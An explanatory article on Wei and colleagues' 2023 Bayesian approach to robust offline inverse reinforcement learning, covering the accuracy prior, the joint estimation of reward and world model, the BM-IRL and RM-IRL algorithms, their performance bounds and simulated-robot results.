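# Ran Wei's Bayesian approach to robust inverse reinforcement learning

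## Inferring goals from recorded behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function that explains an agent's recorded behaviour. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) propose a way to do this from the record alone, without access to the environment or an accurate simulator. Their method infers both what the agent wants and how it believes the world works. They find that assuming at the outset that the agent understands the world well produces a policy that guards against the worst case in situations the data don't cover.

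The paper is by Ran Wei, Chenliang Li and Alfredo Garcia of Texas A&M University; Siliang Zeng and Mingyi Hong of the University of Minnesota; and Anthony McDonald of the University of Wisconsin. It appeared in the proceedings of the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning.

### A driver who brakes early

A driver approaching a junction might start to brake long before most people would. The *state* s is the situation at one moment, in this case the car's speed and its distance from the junction. The *action* a is what the driver does with the pedals. The *dynamics* P(s′|s,a) give the probability of each next state s′ after an action. For example, hard braking stops the car quickly on dry tarmac but may not on ice. The *reward* R(s,a) measures how much the driver likes or dislikes taking that action in that state. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With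 γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

A driver who brakes early before a junction may know that the road is dry but dislike approaching at speed. Or the driver may have no such dislike but wrongly believe that the road is icy and that braking later would send the car sliding into the cross traffic. The recording looks the same in both cases. The difference matters when designing a car to serve this driver, because the cautious driver would want early braking on every road, while the mistaken one would be happy to brake later once told there was no ice. An analyst who assumes that drivers know the true dynamics will mistake the false belief for caution.

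### Choice with some randomness

No driver is perfectly consistent, so a method that learns from behaviour needs a rule of choice that tolerates variation. Wei and colleagues use a standard one. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of its rewards plus a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The best policy under that objective satisfies three equations:

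π(a|s) ∝ exp Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Q is the expected value of taking action a now and choosing well afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value V of the next state, averaged over the next states the dynamics allow. V behaves like a softened maximum of Q over the actions. It is never lower than the Q of the best action, and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

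The exponential turns differences in Q into ratios of probability. If early braking has a Q of 2 and late braking a Q of 1, the driver brakes early about 73 per cent of the time. If the gap is 5, the figure is over 99 per cent. Better actions are more likely, but none is certain, because the entropy bonus always rewards some randomness. Behaviour depends only on the sum of R and γE[V], so it doesn't reveal which term makes the driver prefer early braking. A difference of 1 in Q could come from R, if the driver is cautious, or from γE[V], if the driver expects a skid.

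Economists derived the same model from different assumptions. In dynamic discrete choice models, which go back to John Rust's 1987 study of bus-engine replacement, the agent always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a random shock that the agent sees and the analyst does not. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution of suitable scale, the choice probabilities exactly equal the entropy-regularised ones, so no record of states and actions can distinguish the two explanations. The randomness in the rule may therefore reflect reasons missing from the recording rather than errors by the driver.

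With this rule in hand, IRL becomes a problem of maximum likelihood. Let R_θ be a reward function with adjustable parameters θ, and let π̂_θ be the policy that is optimal for it. The task is then

max over θ of E_D [ Σₜ γᵗ log π̂_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where D is the set of recorded trajectories. In words: choose the reward whose optimal policy best predicts what the demonstrator did. The problem has one optimisation inside another, since each candidate reward calls for its own optimal policy. Practical algorithms alternate between the two. They improve the learner's policy a little under the current reward, then raise the reward on what the demonstrator did and lower it on what the learner does. Once the two kinds of behaviour earn the same under every adjustment of the reward, there is nothing left to correct. The lowering step requires samples of the learner's behaviour, and to get those somebody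 has to run the learner in the real environment or in a good simulator.

### When the recording is all there is

Learning by trial and error in the real environment is often not an option. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, give clinical decision-making and autonomous driving as cases where safety rules it out. In this offline setting, researchers usually use two-stage estimation. They first fit a dynamics model P̂ to the recorded transitions, then hold it fixed and run IRL in it as though it were the real environment.

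The model's predictions are supported by evidence only in situations the data cover. A model fitted to recordings of careful drivers has no data on a sharp bend at 120 km/h, and may wrongly predict that the car stays on the road. If the current reward favours speed, training will teach the learner to take the bend at that speed, a failure known as model exploitation. In IRL, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, errors in the model can also cause errors in the reward, because each reward update compares the demonstrator's behaviour with the learner's simulated trips.

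Zeng and colleagues show that replacing the true dynamics with a model P̂ gives a more tractable objective, which differs from the true likelihood by at most a constant times γ/(1−γ) times the model's average error on the state–action pairs that the demonstrator visits. At γ = 0.99 the factor γ/(1−γ) is 99, so even a small model error allows a large gap. The dataset needs to cover only the situations the demonstrator encounters, not every possible one. But the bound concerns how well a reward explains the recordings, and it guarantees nothing about a learner that strays from the demonstrator's path.

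The learner in this method maximises reward plus a term U(s,a), a "pessimistic" penalty that lowers the score of any state–action pair where the model is uncertain. A common way to gauge the uncertainty is to train several networks on the same transitions and measure how much their predictions disagree. On simulated robot-control benchmarks, the method beat earlier offline methods by a wide margin, especially when there were few demonstrations.

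Wei and colleagues object that someone has to choose the measure of uncertainty and decide how heavily to weigh it, and that the penalty helps only if it identifies the situations that really are unfamiliar. Networks that learn from the same data can agree with one another and all be wrong, while too heavy a penalty keeps the learner on the recorded path. Zeng, Li, Garcia and Hong, who wrote the paper with the penalty, are also four of the six people who wrote the paper without one.

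Two-stage estimation has another limitation that no penalty fixes. It uses the frozen model both as an estimate of the true dynamics and as a substitute for the demonstrator's beliefs about them. Because the first stage fits the model only to observed state transitions, the driver's early braking does not influence the model, even though it is a fairly strong hint about what the driver thinks of the road surface.

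### Where joint estimation came from

The idea of inferring beliefs and desires from the same behaviour comes from cognitive science. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) begin with a student, Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. The most natural explanation is that he wants a book and falsely believes the library is open, but he might also be nearly sure it is closed and need the book badly enough to try. Because a stronger desire can explain the same action as a stronger belief, an observer has to infer the two jointly.

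To test whether people do this, they showed 16 participants animations of a student looking for lunch among food trucks, some of them hidden behind a building. In one case, the student walks past the Korean truck, finds the Lebanese truck round the corner and turns back to the Korean one. The best explanation is that the student was hoping for the Mexican truck, which never appears. Participants rated what the student wanted and what the student had expected to find. Their ratings correlated with the model's inferences at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlations were only 0.67 and 0.11 for a simpler model in which the student always knows where every truck is, much as standard IRL assumes a demonstrator who knows the dynamics. Because the student was animated, the experiment could measure only the model's agreement with human observers, not its accuracy about a real mind. It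 also covered only beliefs about where things are, not beliefs about how actions work.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues brought beliefs about dynamics into IRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016). Their algorithm, SERD, has separate parameters for the agent's reward, the agent's believed dynamics and the real dynamics, and fits them all to make the recordings as probable as possible. This lets it use the agent's actions to learn about transitions that nobody recorded. For example, if travellers keep going round a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross. In a grid world drawn from satellite images, where a move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in the forest, SERD recovered more accurate dynamics than a method that fitted them beforehand, and needed far fewer demonstrations.

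However, the test left out the most interesting case, an expert who is wrong about the dynamics. Herman and colleagues assumed that the simulated expert knew the true dynamics, so they used one model for both the believed and the real dynamics. The recorded transitions therefore also constrained the estimate of the believed dynamics. Wei and colleagues later imposed this constraint through an explicit accuracy prior, the assumption that the demonstrator's world model predicts those transitions well. SERD was also suited only to small problems, since it repeatedly solves the planning problem over a full table of states and actions.

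Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) focused on false beliefs in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They argue that much human error is sensible action based on a wrong picture of the world, such as when a driver skids on an icy road. They showed in a grid world that an IRL method that ignores false beliefs learns the wrong reward. In a study with 12 people playing the game Lunar Lander, they inferred a set of believed dynamics that explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

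They first learned the beliefs on tasks whose rewards they already knew, then inferred rewards on other tasks, rather than estimating both together. They report that finding the right beliefs usually became too difficult when the rewards were also unknown. The problem is hard even with a single known task, because a world model in which every action leads straight to the goal is consistent with anything the player does.

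Wei came to the problem through research on driving. In *World Model Learning from Demonstrations with Active Inference* (2023), first presented at a workshop in September 2022, Wei, Garcia and colleagues set out to learn drivers' world models and preferences from 1,027 drone recordings of one car following another on a highway. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience and cognitive science that an agent perceives and acts to reduce surprise, the gap between what it senses and what it prefers to sense. Three of the seven authors worked at Waymo, the self-driving car company. The acknowledgements describe their role as "solely consulting", which included helping to set the technical direction.

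On simulated roads, the learned drivers mostly kept to their lane and never hit the car in front, but some drifted by as much as 15 metres without correcting. Wei and colleagues traced this to wrong predictions about states that rarely appear in the recordings because competent drivers seldom get into them, and likened it to model exploitation. They tried rewarding the world model for predicting observations accurately, with a weight of 0.01, but saw no noticeable improvement in the driving. Giving the model better inputs, taken from a theory of how people steer, helped more.

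A later version of the driving work used the accuracy prior itself. In *Learning an Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control*, Wei, Garcia and colleagues (2025) report that their model outperformed ones that simply imitate recorded actions. It was still inaccurate in extreme situations and collided more often than a rule-based baseline. They attribute this to a dataset with no crashes and few close calls, so the prior did not make up for the missing data, at least in this application.

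The 2023 method draws on both lines of work. The same six authors first presented it at a workshop on theory of mind, the older of the two, at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), under the title *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Bayesian Theory of Mind*. The conference version kept the model but dropped "Theory of Mind" from the title. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated beliefs to explain people's mistakes, in small and tightly constrained settings. Wei and colleagues were instead chiefly interested in a demonstrator who is nearly right about the world, and they applied joint estimation to simulated robots with continuous movements.

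## How reward and world model are inferred together

### Why behaviour has no unique explanation

The driver who brakes early is not a special case. Wei and colleagues prove that joint estimation has no unique answer unless the analyst assumes something about what the demonstrator is likely to believe. Suppose that a reward R and a world model P̂ explain the behaviour, and that V gives the state values they imply. Then for any other world model P̂′, the reward

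R′(s,a) = R(s,a) − γ Σ [P̂′(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)] V(s′), summing over next states s′,

explains the behaviour just as well. The proof is short. Moving from P̂ to P̂′ changes the expected value of the next state, and R′ subtracts exactly the discounted change, so Q stays the same for every action in every state. V and the policy depend only on Q, so they stay the same too.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and an action leads to a state worth either 10 or 0. A demonstrator who thinks the good outcome has a probability of 0.5 expects a discounted future value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. One who thinks the probability is 0.9 expects 8.1. If the second demonstrator's reward for the action is lower by 3.6, the two choose it equally often, and more recordings won't distinguish them unless their beliefs change. If both learn that the true probability is 0.5, the first demonstrator behaves as before, but the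 second's Q-value for the action falls by 3.6, which reduces the odds of choosing it by a factor of about 37.

A further ambiguity remains even when the analyst knows the demonstrator's world model exactly. As Kang explains, adding Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] to the reward, for any bounded function Φ of the state, leaves behaviour unchanged. This adds Φ of the current state and subtracts the discounted Φ of the state the agent expects next. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel, except for the one at the starting state, which the agent can't influence. From a recording, the analyst can at best learn log π(a|s), which equals Q − V. Together, the two results mean that the analyst can pick any world model and any state values and still find a reward that fits.

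The problem is easier if the observer knows what the agent wants. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives a theorem for an agent with known utility that responds to many different changes in its environment. If its responses are all close to optimal, they determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. In offline IRL, by contrast, the reward is unknown and the recordings usually come from a single environment.

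Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a broader result, that even perfect knowledge of the environment and a person's policy doesn't determine the person's reward. They split the policy into a reward and a "planner", the rule that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. Any reward fits the policy if paired with a suitable planner. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some of the simplest are absurd. In one, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else. In another, that reward has the opposite sign and the person always picks the worst action.

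Wei and colleagues allow much less freedom than this. Their demonstrator plans well, apart from some randomness, and can go wrong only by having false beliefs about the dynamics. The reward is still undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add assumptions that observation can't supply. The strictest assumption about beliefs is that they match the real probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes this assumption as strong. Wei and colleagues use an adjustable version of it.

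### The accuracy prior

Let θ stand for all the unknown parameters, those of the reward and those of the world model. Bayes' rule gives the probability of θ after seeing the recordings D:

Pr(θ|D) ∝ Pr(θ) × ∏ π̂(a|s;θ)

The product runs over all recorded steps and measures how well θ predicts the demonstrator's actions. Pr(θ) is the prior. Wei and colleagues choose

Pr(θ) ∝ exp( λ Σ log P̂(s′|s,a) )

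where the sum runs over the recorded transitions. This is the accuracy prior, and λ sets how strongly it favours world models that predict those transitions well. Taking logarithms and averaging over the data gives the objective:

max over θ of E_D [ log π̂(a|s;θ) + λ log P̂(s′|s,a) ]

Here π̂ must be the optimal policy for the reward and world model in θ. The first term measures the fit to the actions, and the second measures the fit to the transitions.

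The earlier example shows what λ does. Suppose the demonstrator took the action 100 times and the good outcome followed 50 times. The two explanations, with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9, predict the actions equally well, so only the prior can distinguish them. The belief of 0.5 predicts the outcomes better, by about 51 units of log-likelihood, so the prior favours it by a factor of e^(51λ). This factor is about 1.05 at λ = 0.001, which barely separates the two explanations, and about a hundred billion at λ = 0.5.

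With λ near 0, the world model can be whatever best explains the actions. At λ = 1, actions and transitions count equally, as in an ordinary likelihood for a demonstrator whose beliefs match the real dynamics. With a large λ, the world model has to fit the recorded transitions, and the actions influence it mainly where no transitions were recorded. This still differs from two-stage estimation, which fixes the whole model before using the actions.

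Wei and colleagues describe SERD, the earlier joint method, as having no prior on accuracy or a very weak one, and conclude that it can't in general recover the reward. This description fits SERD's general form, where the recorded transitions don't constrain the agent's believed dynamics. It doesn't fit the experiments by Herman and colleagues, who used one model for both the believed and the real dynamics, which amounts to λ = 1. Their reward also had only two adjustable weights, one for the brightness of the satellite image and one for the goal. A reward that simple can't offset an arbitrary change in beliefs, so it rules out most of the alternatives in the unidentifiability proof.

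The effect of λ depends on how flexible the reward is. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, it can compensate for any world model. The actions give no reason to prefer an inaccurate model, so in principle any λ above 0 is enough for the transition data to determine the model. If the reward is more restricted, a distorted world model may predict the actions better than an accurate one, and λ sets how heavily that distortion is penalized. No value of λ removes the ambiguity that Kang describes, and the prior doesn't apply to actions that nobody recorded. Wei and colleagues say only that the prior alleviates the problem "to some extent".

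### In what sense the method is Bayesian

Wei and colleagues use the data in the prior itself, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the analyst chooses the prior before looking at the data. They leave the real transition probabilities out of the likelihood because these don't depend on θ, but their prior includes the probability that the demonstrator's world model assigns to the recorded transitions. This can be read as an assumption that the demonstrator learned about the world from experience much like the recordings. In practice, the prior works like a second, weighted term in the likelihood.

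The accuracy prior constrains only the dynamics part of θ and makes no assumption about which rewards are plausible. Earlier Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, instead addressed the ambiguity of rewards while holding the dynamics fixed.

The algorithms return only the single most probable θ, known as the maximum a posteriori estimate. Wei and colleagues say that standard approximation methods could produce the full posterior with little change to the approach, but they don't compute it. Unlike a single estimate, the full posterior would show how many other combinations of reward and belief fit nearly as well, which matters if somebody plans to act on the result. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) pursues this idea for AI systems. It examines which actions an AI might take in a changed environment, given the uncertainty about what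 it believes, rather than picking one world model.

### One round of training

The objective is hard to optimise because improving θ requires knowing how the optimal policy would change in response. A computer can work this out exactly for a small table of states, but not for continuous movements. Reddy and colleagues worked around this with a neural network that represents Q directly, but Wei and colleagues note that this approach doesn't extend straightforwardly to continuous actions. BM-IRL, Wei and colleagues' general algorithm for joint estimation, relies on simulated samples instead.

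It starts from a formula for how the log-probability of a recorded action responds to a small change in θ:

∇ log π̂(a|s) = ∇Q(s,a) − E[∇Q(s,ã)], with ã drawn from the learner's policy

To make the recorded action more likely, the algorithm has to raise its Q relative to the average Q of the actions the learner would choose. It can raise the rewards along the path that follows the action, with later rewards discounted, or change the world model so that the path is more likely to pass through valuable states.

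Each round of training has four steps:

1. The learner's policy trains for a while in the current world model, under the current reward. It doesn't need to become fully optimal, because the policy updates run faster than the others and it can keep up.
2. The algorithm draws recorded states together with the demonstrator's actions and simulates what follows. It also draws recorded states, lets the learner choose the action, and simulates what follows from that.
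3. The reward takes one gradient step, up along the paths that began with the demonstrator's actions and down along the paths that began with the learner's.
4. The world model takes several gradient steps. These raise the expected value of the next states along the demonstrator's paths and lower it along the learner's, while a further term rewards accurate prediction of the recorded transitions.

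The paths that Wei and colleagues call "real" and "fake" are both almost entirely simulated. Only the first state and action of a "real" path come from the recordings. The world model then supplies every later state, and the learner's policy supplies every later action. The two kinds of path therefore differ systematically only in how they begin, and the difference can be faint. Wei and colleagues think this weak, noisy signal is one reason BM-IRL can swing between near-optimal and middling performance during training. Another likely reason is that the world model keeps changing while the policy trains in it.

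In the fourth step, the algorithm samples a next state from the world model and compares its value with the value the learner expected at that point. On a demonstrator's path, the update makes better-than-expected states more likely and worse ones less likely, and it does the opposite on a learner's path. Two weights control how strongly this comparison and the recorded transitions affect the model, and their ratio serves as λ.

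For the driver at the junction, suppose the learner currently brakes late. The third step raises the reward for early braking and lowers it for late braking. The fourth step changes the world model so that it predicts better outcomes after early braking and worse ones after late braking, perhaps by making a skid more likely. In effect, the algorithm tries out two explanations at once, that the driver dislikes speed and that the driver believes the road is icy. Recordings of early braking limit how far the model's predictions about it can shift, but if the driver never brakes late, no recordings limit the predictions about late braking.

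Without the prior, this procedure can make the world model falsely optimistic about the demonstrator's actions. The comparison measures only whether those actions look better than the learner's, and predicting better outcomes for them works as well as raising their reward. Once the learner acts like the demonstrator, the two sides of the comparison balance and the procedure stops making the model more optimistic, but nothing corrects the existing optimism. The inferred reward can then be too low for an action whose consequences the model overrates, as in the earlier example.

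### A test on a small grid

Wei and colleagues looked for this effect in a 5×5 grid. A simulated demonstrator travels from the lower left corner to the upper right with a discount factor of 0.7, and every legal move is deterministic. The inferred reward of each square is the logarithm of the probability that the square is the target, and the 25 probabilities add up to 1. In the true answer, the upper right corner has probability 1.

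Wei and colleagues trained three BM-IRL learners, with λ set to 0.001, 0.5 and 10, on 100 trajectories of 50 steps each. They compared these with a two-stage learner that used the same update rule for the reward. All four gave the true goal the highest probability of any square but differed in how much probability they gave to squares further from it.

| Learner | Probability on the goal corner | Probability on the corner and the two squares beside it |
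|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-stage | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| BM-IRL, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| BM-IRL, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| BM-IRL, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

With the weakest prior, joint estimation located the goal less precisely than two-stage estimation did, and put 0.11 on a square diagonally next to the start. The improvement came from combining joint estimation with a meaningful accuracy prior. Raising λ from 0.5 to 10 made almost no difference to the inferred goal.

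To inspect the world models, Wei and colleagues had each learner simulate 100 trips in its own model and looked for diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow. The two-stage learner and the BM-IRL learner with λ = 0.001 made many more of these than the other two, and among the BM-IRL learners the number fell as λ rose. The two-stage learner's illegal moves went in fairly random directions, as expected where a model has little data to fit. Those of the BM-IRL learners with lower λ tended to point towards the goal. This is the false optimism expected from the gradients, since the demonstrator's moves look better than they are in a model that lets them cut corners.

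The reward in this test depends only on the square, not on the action, so it can't offset every change in the world model. This makes the problem easier than the general one and gives λ a trade-off to control. The test also uses a single small grid and three values of λ.

The grid experiment doesn't show whether the method can recover a demonstrator's false belief. In the workshop version, Wei and colleagues say the demonstrator's world model "may be inaccurate", but the experiment doesn't give the demonstrator a wrong idea of the rules. They count every difference between the inferred model and the real grid as an error. A direct test would use a demonstrator who wrongly believes, say, that a certain square is impassable, and check whether the method finds that belief and still infers the right goal. A high λ could then do harm, because it would pull the inferred world model towards the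 truth wherever the recordings show what really happens.

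## Why the learned policy is robust, and how far

The 2023 paper's main theoretical observation is that the demonstrator's actions make the world model more pessimistic where there are no recordings for the accuracy prior to use.

### Where the pessimism comes from

Suppose the driver in the recordings always brakes early. Early braking has a reward of 0 and leads to a state with a value of 10, so with γ = 0.9 its Q is 9. Late braking has a reward of 1, because it saves time, and leads either to the same state or to a crash with a value of 0. The recordings contain no late braking, so the model can assign any probability to the safe outcome. If that probability is 1, late braking has a Q of 10 and the learner brakes late about 73 per cent of the time. If it is 0, late braking has a Q of 1 and the learner brakes early more than 99.9 per cent of the time. With the rewards held fixed, the model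 in which late braking ends in a crash therefore fits the recordings better.

Wei and colleagues derive the general case by splitting the likelihood into parts, using a result from Zeng and colleagues. They start from log π̂(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and replace Q with R + γE[V(s′)]. When they add up the discounted steps of a trajectory, each step contributes a prediction of the next state's value, and the following step subtracts that state's actual V. If the model is accurate, these cancel on average and only the V of the starting state is left over. The result is

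E_D[ Σₜ γᵗ log π̂(aₜ|sₜ) ] = E_D[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ) ] − E[V(s₀)] + T1

The first term is the reward on the demonstrator's recorded behaviour, and the second is the value the learner expects from the start, calculated in the world model. T1 is the discounted sum of the model's errors about the value of the next state, measured along the demonstrator's path. It is positive when the model overrates the outcomes of the demonstrator's actions, so it produces the false optimism seen in the grid experiment.

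A large λ makes the model fit the recorded transitions, which keeps T1 small, and Wei and colleagues then drop T1 from the objective. The world model that best satisfies the rest of the objective is the one that gives the learner the lowest expected value. Since the model's predictions for the recorded transitions are nearly fixed, it can lower that value only in situations the data don't cover. The policy maximises its value in the same model, so it learns to do as well as it can under the worst dynamics consistent with the data.

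The size of T1 depends on the model's error ε, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted next states along the demonstrator's path. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. Wei and colleagues prove that T1 is at most γR_max√(2ε)/(1−γ)², where R_max is the largest absolute reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, this bound guarantees that T1 is below 1 only if ε is about 0.000000005 or less. T1 may be far smaller than its bound, but the proof doesn't show that a realistic model is accurate enough for T1 to be negligible.

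The trade-off between reward and beliefs applies here too. In the example, cutting the reward for late braking by 9 fits the recordings as well as predicting a crash does, so joint estimation can produce pessimistic dynamics but doesn't have to. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues keep the reward between -10 and 10 and update the world model 50 times for each reward update, which leaves the model plenty of room to adjust.

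### Robust planning and RAMBO

Planning against the worst case is an older idea. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner considers a whole set of possible dynamics and picks the policy whose worst result over that set is best. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turned this into a practical algorithm, RAMBO, for offline reinforcement learning, where the dataset includes the rewards. They build on a formulation by Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun:

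max over π of min over P̂ in M of the value of π in P̂

M is the set of models that nearly agree with the best-fitting model, on average, over the recorded transitions. The average covers only the dataset, so M doesn't restrict what a model predicts elsewhere. Uehara and Sun prove that M contains the true dynamics with high probability. When it does, a policy's real return can't be lower than its value under the worst model in M.

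RAMBO alternates between improving the policy and making the model worse for it. The model's update minimises

(adversarial weight) × (value of the policy in P̂) − E_D[ log P̂ ]

The algorithm lowers the first term the same way BM-IRL lowers the value of the learner's paths, and the adversarial weight sets how strongly each update lowers it. The second term keeps the predictions accurate on the recorded transitions.

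RM-IRL, the simpler of the two algorithms that Wei and colleagues propose, uses the same update with an inferred reward in place of the recorded one. They built it on RAMBO's published code. BM-IRL simulates two paths, but RM-IRL simulates only the learner's. Its reward update compares that path with a real segment of the demonstrator's trajectory. Its world-model update keeps the term that lowers the predicted value of the learner's actions but omits the term that raises the predicted value of the demonstrator's actions.

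This removes the direct cause of false optimism and gives the reward a clearer signal. It also stops the demonstrator's choices from directly shaping the world model. In RM-IRL, those choices affect the model only by changing the reward, which changes the values that the model update lowers. As a method, RM-IRL is closer to RAMBO with a learned reward than to inferring what the demonstrator believes.

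The guarantee behind RAMBO doesn't fully apply to either algorithm, because it covers the exact worst case in M, while both take approximate gradient steps with a fixed weight. Also, in IRL, a lower bound on the return under the inferred reward is useful only if that reward is right.

### What the performance theorem covers

Wei and colleagues give a guarantee of their own, Theorem 3.1. Let J be the total discounted reward, plus the entropy bonus, that a policy earns in the real environment. The theorem limits the gap between the learner π̂ and the demonstrator π:

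|J(π̂) − J(π)| ≤ ε_π/(1−γ) + γ(C+1)R_max√(2ε_P)/(1−γ)²

Here ε_π is the average negative log-probability that the learner assigns to the demonstrator's actions, and ε_P is the model's KL error on the demonstrator's path. C is an upper limit on the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the demonstrator's for any state–action pair.

With γ = 0.99 (the value in the robot experiments), R_max = 1, C = 1, no policy error and a model error ε_P of 0.0001, the bound is about 280. Every policy's total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100 in this case, so the gap between two policies can't exceed 200 anyway, and the bound adds no information. It becomes informative only when ε_P falls below about 0.00005. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 20, a tenth of the full range, requires an ε_P of about 0.0000005. The bound is this loose largely because the horizon is long. At γ = 0.9, a model error of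 0.0001 gives a bound of 2.5, when the largest possible gap is 20.

These figures also understate the theorem's bound. Visit frequencies add up to 1 for both policies, so C can equal 1 only if the learner visits every state–action pair as often as the demonstrator does. The policy error ε_π includes the demonstrator's own randomness, so it can be zero only if the demonstrator is perfectly predictable. If a driver brakes early 73 per cent of the time, this randomness adds about 58 to the bound even when the learner copies the driver perfectly.

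The assumption about C matters most for robustness. If the learner goes somewhere the demonstrator never went, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, yet worst-case planning is meant to handle this case. The theorem also doesn't depend on worst-case training, so a two-stage model with the same accuracy on the demonstrator's path would get the same bound. The theorem does support the accuracy prior, and Wei and colleagues use the theorem mainly to argue that earlier joint methods without such a prior shouldn't be expected to perform well.

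The theorem by Uehara and Sun that Rigter and colleagues cite is better suited to the purpose. It also contains a factor of 1/(1−γ)², but its coverage condition applies to the comparison policy, not to the learner's. If the data cover the demonstrator's behaviour well, the learner can't do much worse than the demonstrator. An equivalent result for IRL would also have to account for errors in the inferred reward, and Wei and colleagues don't prove one.

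### Results on simulated robots

The main evidence for robustness is therefore experimental. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested both algorithms on three simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine. HalfCheetah and Walker2D have two legs, and Hopper has one. The data came from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. Each learner received 10 trajectories from an expert policy and, for training the world model, a much larger set of transitions of one of three types. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from everything that policy did while it was learning, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of medium and expert behaviour.

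The ten demonstrations were thus only a small part of the data. The accuracy prior also meant something slightly different than in the theory, since it rewarded the demonstrator's supposed world model for predicting transitions that came largely from weaker policies. The adversarial term had a weight of 0.01 and accurate prediction had a weight of 1, so λ was 100.

There were four baselines. Behaviour cloning simply learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. ValueDICE imitates the demonstrator without a world model. *CLARE* (2023) is a cautious model-based IRL method that tries to match a blend of the expert and the other data. Offline ML-IRL is the two-stage method with a pessimistic penalty. Wei and colleagues didn't rerun these but took the scores from Zeng and colleagues, whose results for 10 trajectories are given here as percentages of the demonstrator's return:

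| Robot and transition data | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Offline ML-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 92 | 98 | 96 | 70 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 92 | 98 | 89 | 82 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 92 | 98 | 90 | 95 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 41 | 27 | 7 | 63 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 41 | 27 | 4 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 41 | 27 | 17 | 93 |
| Walker2D, medium | 53 | 57 | 15 | 78 |
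| Walker2D, medium-replay | 53 | 57 | 16 | 76 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 53 | 57 | 60 | 81 |

Behaviour cloning and ValueDICE don't use the transition data, so their scores are the same for all three types. On Hopper they come close to the demonstrator's score without a world model, which leaves little room for a robust method to improve. On the other two robots, offline ML-IRL is the only strong competitor. Zeng and colleagues attribute CLARE's low scores to the fact that it matches all the data, so it learns to imitate a weak policy when most of the data come from one.

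The new algorithms had the best score in six of the nine settings and came very close in two more. Offline ML-IRL clearly beat them in the ninth, HalfCheetah with medium-replay data. The scores are not strictly comparable. Wei and colleagues used five random seeds and D4RL's expert trajectories, excluding any that ended early in a terminal state, such as a fall. Zeng and colleagues used six seeds and trained their own demonstrator. Differences of a few points between the two sets of scores therefore mean little, but the large leads over CLARE and behaviour cloning on HalfCheetah and Walker2D are probably real.

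Wei and colleagues think the most likely reason for the loss is that the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah cover much less of the expert's behaviour, which made adversarial training too conservative. If so, the method did worst when coverage was thin, the condition it was designed for. Results with the true rewards cast doubt on this explanation. Rigter and colleagues report a score of 68.9 for RAMBO on this dataset and 68.2 for MOPO, the penalty-based algorithm that offline ML-IRL uses to train its policy, so RAMBO's worst-case training was evidently not too conservative there when the reward was known. The loss may instead come from learning the reward at the same time, or from different settings.

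BM-IRL beat RM-IRL in seven of the nine settings, as Wei and colleagues had expected because it keeps T1. But its training was unstable, as already described, especially on Hopper with medium data. Its best performance there matched RM-IRL's, but its performance at the end of training was lower on average and varied widely between seeds. Someone working offline can't fix this by stopping training at a good moment, because finding one requires running the policy in the real environment. BM-IRL also needed more randomness in its policy to stay stable, larger batches of simulated paths, and 500 rounds of training instead of 300.

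### How hard to push the model

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of worst-case training, because offline ML-IRL differs from the new methods in other ways too. The most direct evidence comes at the end of the paper's appendix, where Wei and colleagues report, without scores, that a small adversarial weight led to severe model exploitation. When Rigter and colleagues set RAMBO's adversarial weight to zero, the total score over 12 robot datasets fell from 826 to 694, though zero worked best on some datasets.

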